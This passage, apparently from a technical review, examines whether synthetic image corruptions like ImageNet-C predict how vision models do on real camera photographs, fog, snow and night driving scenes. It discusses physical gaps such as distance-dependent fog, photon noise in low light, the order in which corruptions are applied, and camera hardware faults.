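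|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | No | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic colour changes | No | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | No | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops and flips only | Yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Basic colour changes | Yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | Yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost 6 points over basic colour changes but lowered it on the camera photographs by 1.3. A developer who used only ImageNet-C would have chosen the version that did worst on those photographs. The basic colour changes included colour jitter, the closest of these augmentations to a synthetic change in exposure, but raised accuracy on the camera photographs by only 0.8 points.

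Training on camera photographs worked much better, with a gain of 6.2 points on new photographs. Part of that gain may be specific to the set-up, because the training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room, and shared several aperture settings. The same training carried over only weakly to synthetic corruptions, raising accuracy on ImageNet-C by 0.8 points.

A second comparison in the same paper suggests the opposite. Baek and colleagues tested ready-made models on the photographs taken with manual settings, and a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4%, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one. With automatic exposure, the scores were 53.3% and 32.2%. These large gains may not be due to augmentation, because Baek and colleagues list the augmented model as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset. The fine-tuning experiment was better controlled,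 but it used only the 1,000 original pictures in the training half, and augmentation may need more images or longer training to help with real cameras. An experiment that trained both models fully on the same data would show which explanation is right.

Camera settings affected accuracy more than any of the training methods did. The ordinary ResNet-50 was 80.1% accurate at its best manual setting, close to its 86.3% on the original pictures. The 80.1% is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the setting by its accuracy on the test photographs. The best setting also depends on the light. With the camera settings fixed, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by as much as 18 points.

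A picture on a screen gives off its own light and has no depth, so ImageNet-ES leaves out shadows and the way lamps reflect from real surfaces. The picture also doesn't move, so a slow shutter causes no motion blur. *ImageNet-ES Diverse*, a successor introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), has 192,000 photographs of things that don't give off light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these are printed pictures under six lighting conditions, compared with two in ImageNet-ES. Prints make the lighting more realistic, but they are still flat. ImageNet-ES Diverse was built to evaluate Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the model. Lens is meant to prevent corruption at the camera rather than train models to cope with it.

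### Real fog, snow and night

Driving datasets allow comparisons on real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a category such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The team tested them on Cityscapes images with each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

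The table shows how closely the models' scores on synthetic and real images agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over synthetic corruptions is a reliable proxy for real conditions, and that researchers don't need to photograph those conditions. That conclusion is too strong for anyone who cares about a particular condition, because synthetic fog poorly predicted which models would handle real fog, though synthetic frost was a better predictor. The weak result for night is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

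The high correlations may also overstate how well robustness carries over, because they compare raw scores. A model that is better at labelling clear streets will probably do better in both synthetic and real snow, even if its robustness to one doesn't carry over to the other. The same effect should have raised the correlation for fog, so the low correlation there is stronger evidence of poor carry-over.

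No model in this comparison was trained on the synthetic weather, so the results don't show whether such training reduces errors in real weather. To find out, researchers could train identical models with and without synthetic fog, then compare their errors on ACDC's foggy photographs. The correlation of 0.349 gives little reason to expect a large gain from training on ImageNet-C's fog, but it doesn't rule one out.

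### What simple operators leave out

One likely reason for the poor match on fog is that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. In uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is $e^{-kd}$, where $d$ is its distance and $k$ depends on how thick the fog is. If a car 50 metres away keeps half its contrast, one 200 metres away keeps only about 6%. ImageNet-C's fog can instead hide the nearby car and leave the distant one clear. Kar and colleagues' depth-based corruptions account for distance, but Agnihotri and colleagues did not include them in their comparison.

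An operator that darkens a finished photograph doesn't reproduce the noise of a real low-light photograph. Suppose a well-lit pixel collects 10,000 photons. Random variation in the number of photons is about the square root of the count, so here it is 100, or 1%. In light a hundred times dimmer, the pixel collects 100 photons and the variation is 10, or 10%. Software that divides the bright photograph's pixel values by 100 leaves the variation at 1%, so the result is as dark as the real photograph but has a tenth of the relative noise. Baek and colleagues note more generally that later processing can't recover information the sensor never recorded.

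A real camera would also adjust to the darkness. It might raise the ISO, slow the shutter and widen the aperture, which add noise, motion blur and a loss of focus at some distances. It would then reduce the noise, correct the colours and compress the file. ImageNet-C tests corruptions like these one at a time. A model could handle each corruption separately and still fail when they occur together, because noise may hide the few details that survive the blur.

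The order of corruptions matters too. Take noise with σ = 0.12 and a Gaussian blur that is 1 pixel wide. If the lens blurs the scene and the sensor then adds noise, the noise keeps its full strength. If software adds the noise first and then blurs the image, the blur averages each pixel's noise with that of its neighbours. For a blur of width $s$, this multiplies the noise's standard deviation by about

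$$\frac{1}{2s\sqrt{\pi}},$$

which reduces it from 0.12 to about 0.034 and leaves soft blotches in place of sharp grain. Both images have "blur and noise" at the same settings. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the order for this reason.

They also argue that a corruption's cause matters as much as its appearance. Defocus depends on the lens and on distance, motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, and smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the image. A detector that is robust to synthetic Gaussian blur may therefore still fail on motion blur or defocus, even if the images look alike.

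Equipment can also fail in ways that ImageNet-C doesn't include. Becker and colleagues tested camera failures including faulty memory, a bad connection between the camera and the computer, and errors in colour conversion. Some of these made detection collapse abruptly, which standard synthetic corruptions represent poorly. Part of the reason may be that the worst memory fault changes pixel values more than any of the ImageNet-C style corruptions they measured. But a bad connection can also scramble or remove parts of the picture, which is different from adding noise to all of it.

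These failures were also simulated in software, so the results expose a gap in the standard benchmarks but don't show how a detector would perform with a broken camera. Becker and colleagues' experiments also treat each image separately, whereas flickering light, dropped frames and a lens that keeps refocusing affect a sequence of images. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them again in the next, but a one-second fault in a 30-frame-per-second camera produces 30 bad images in a row.
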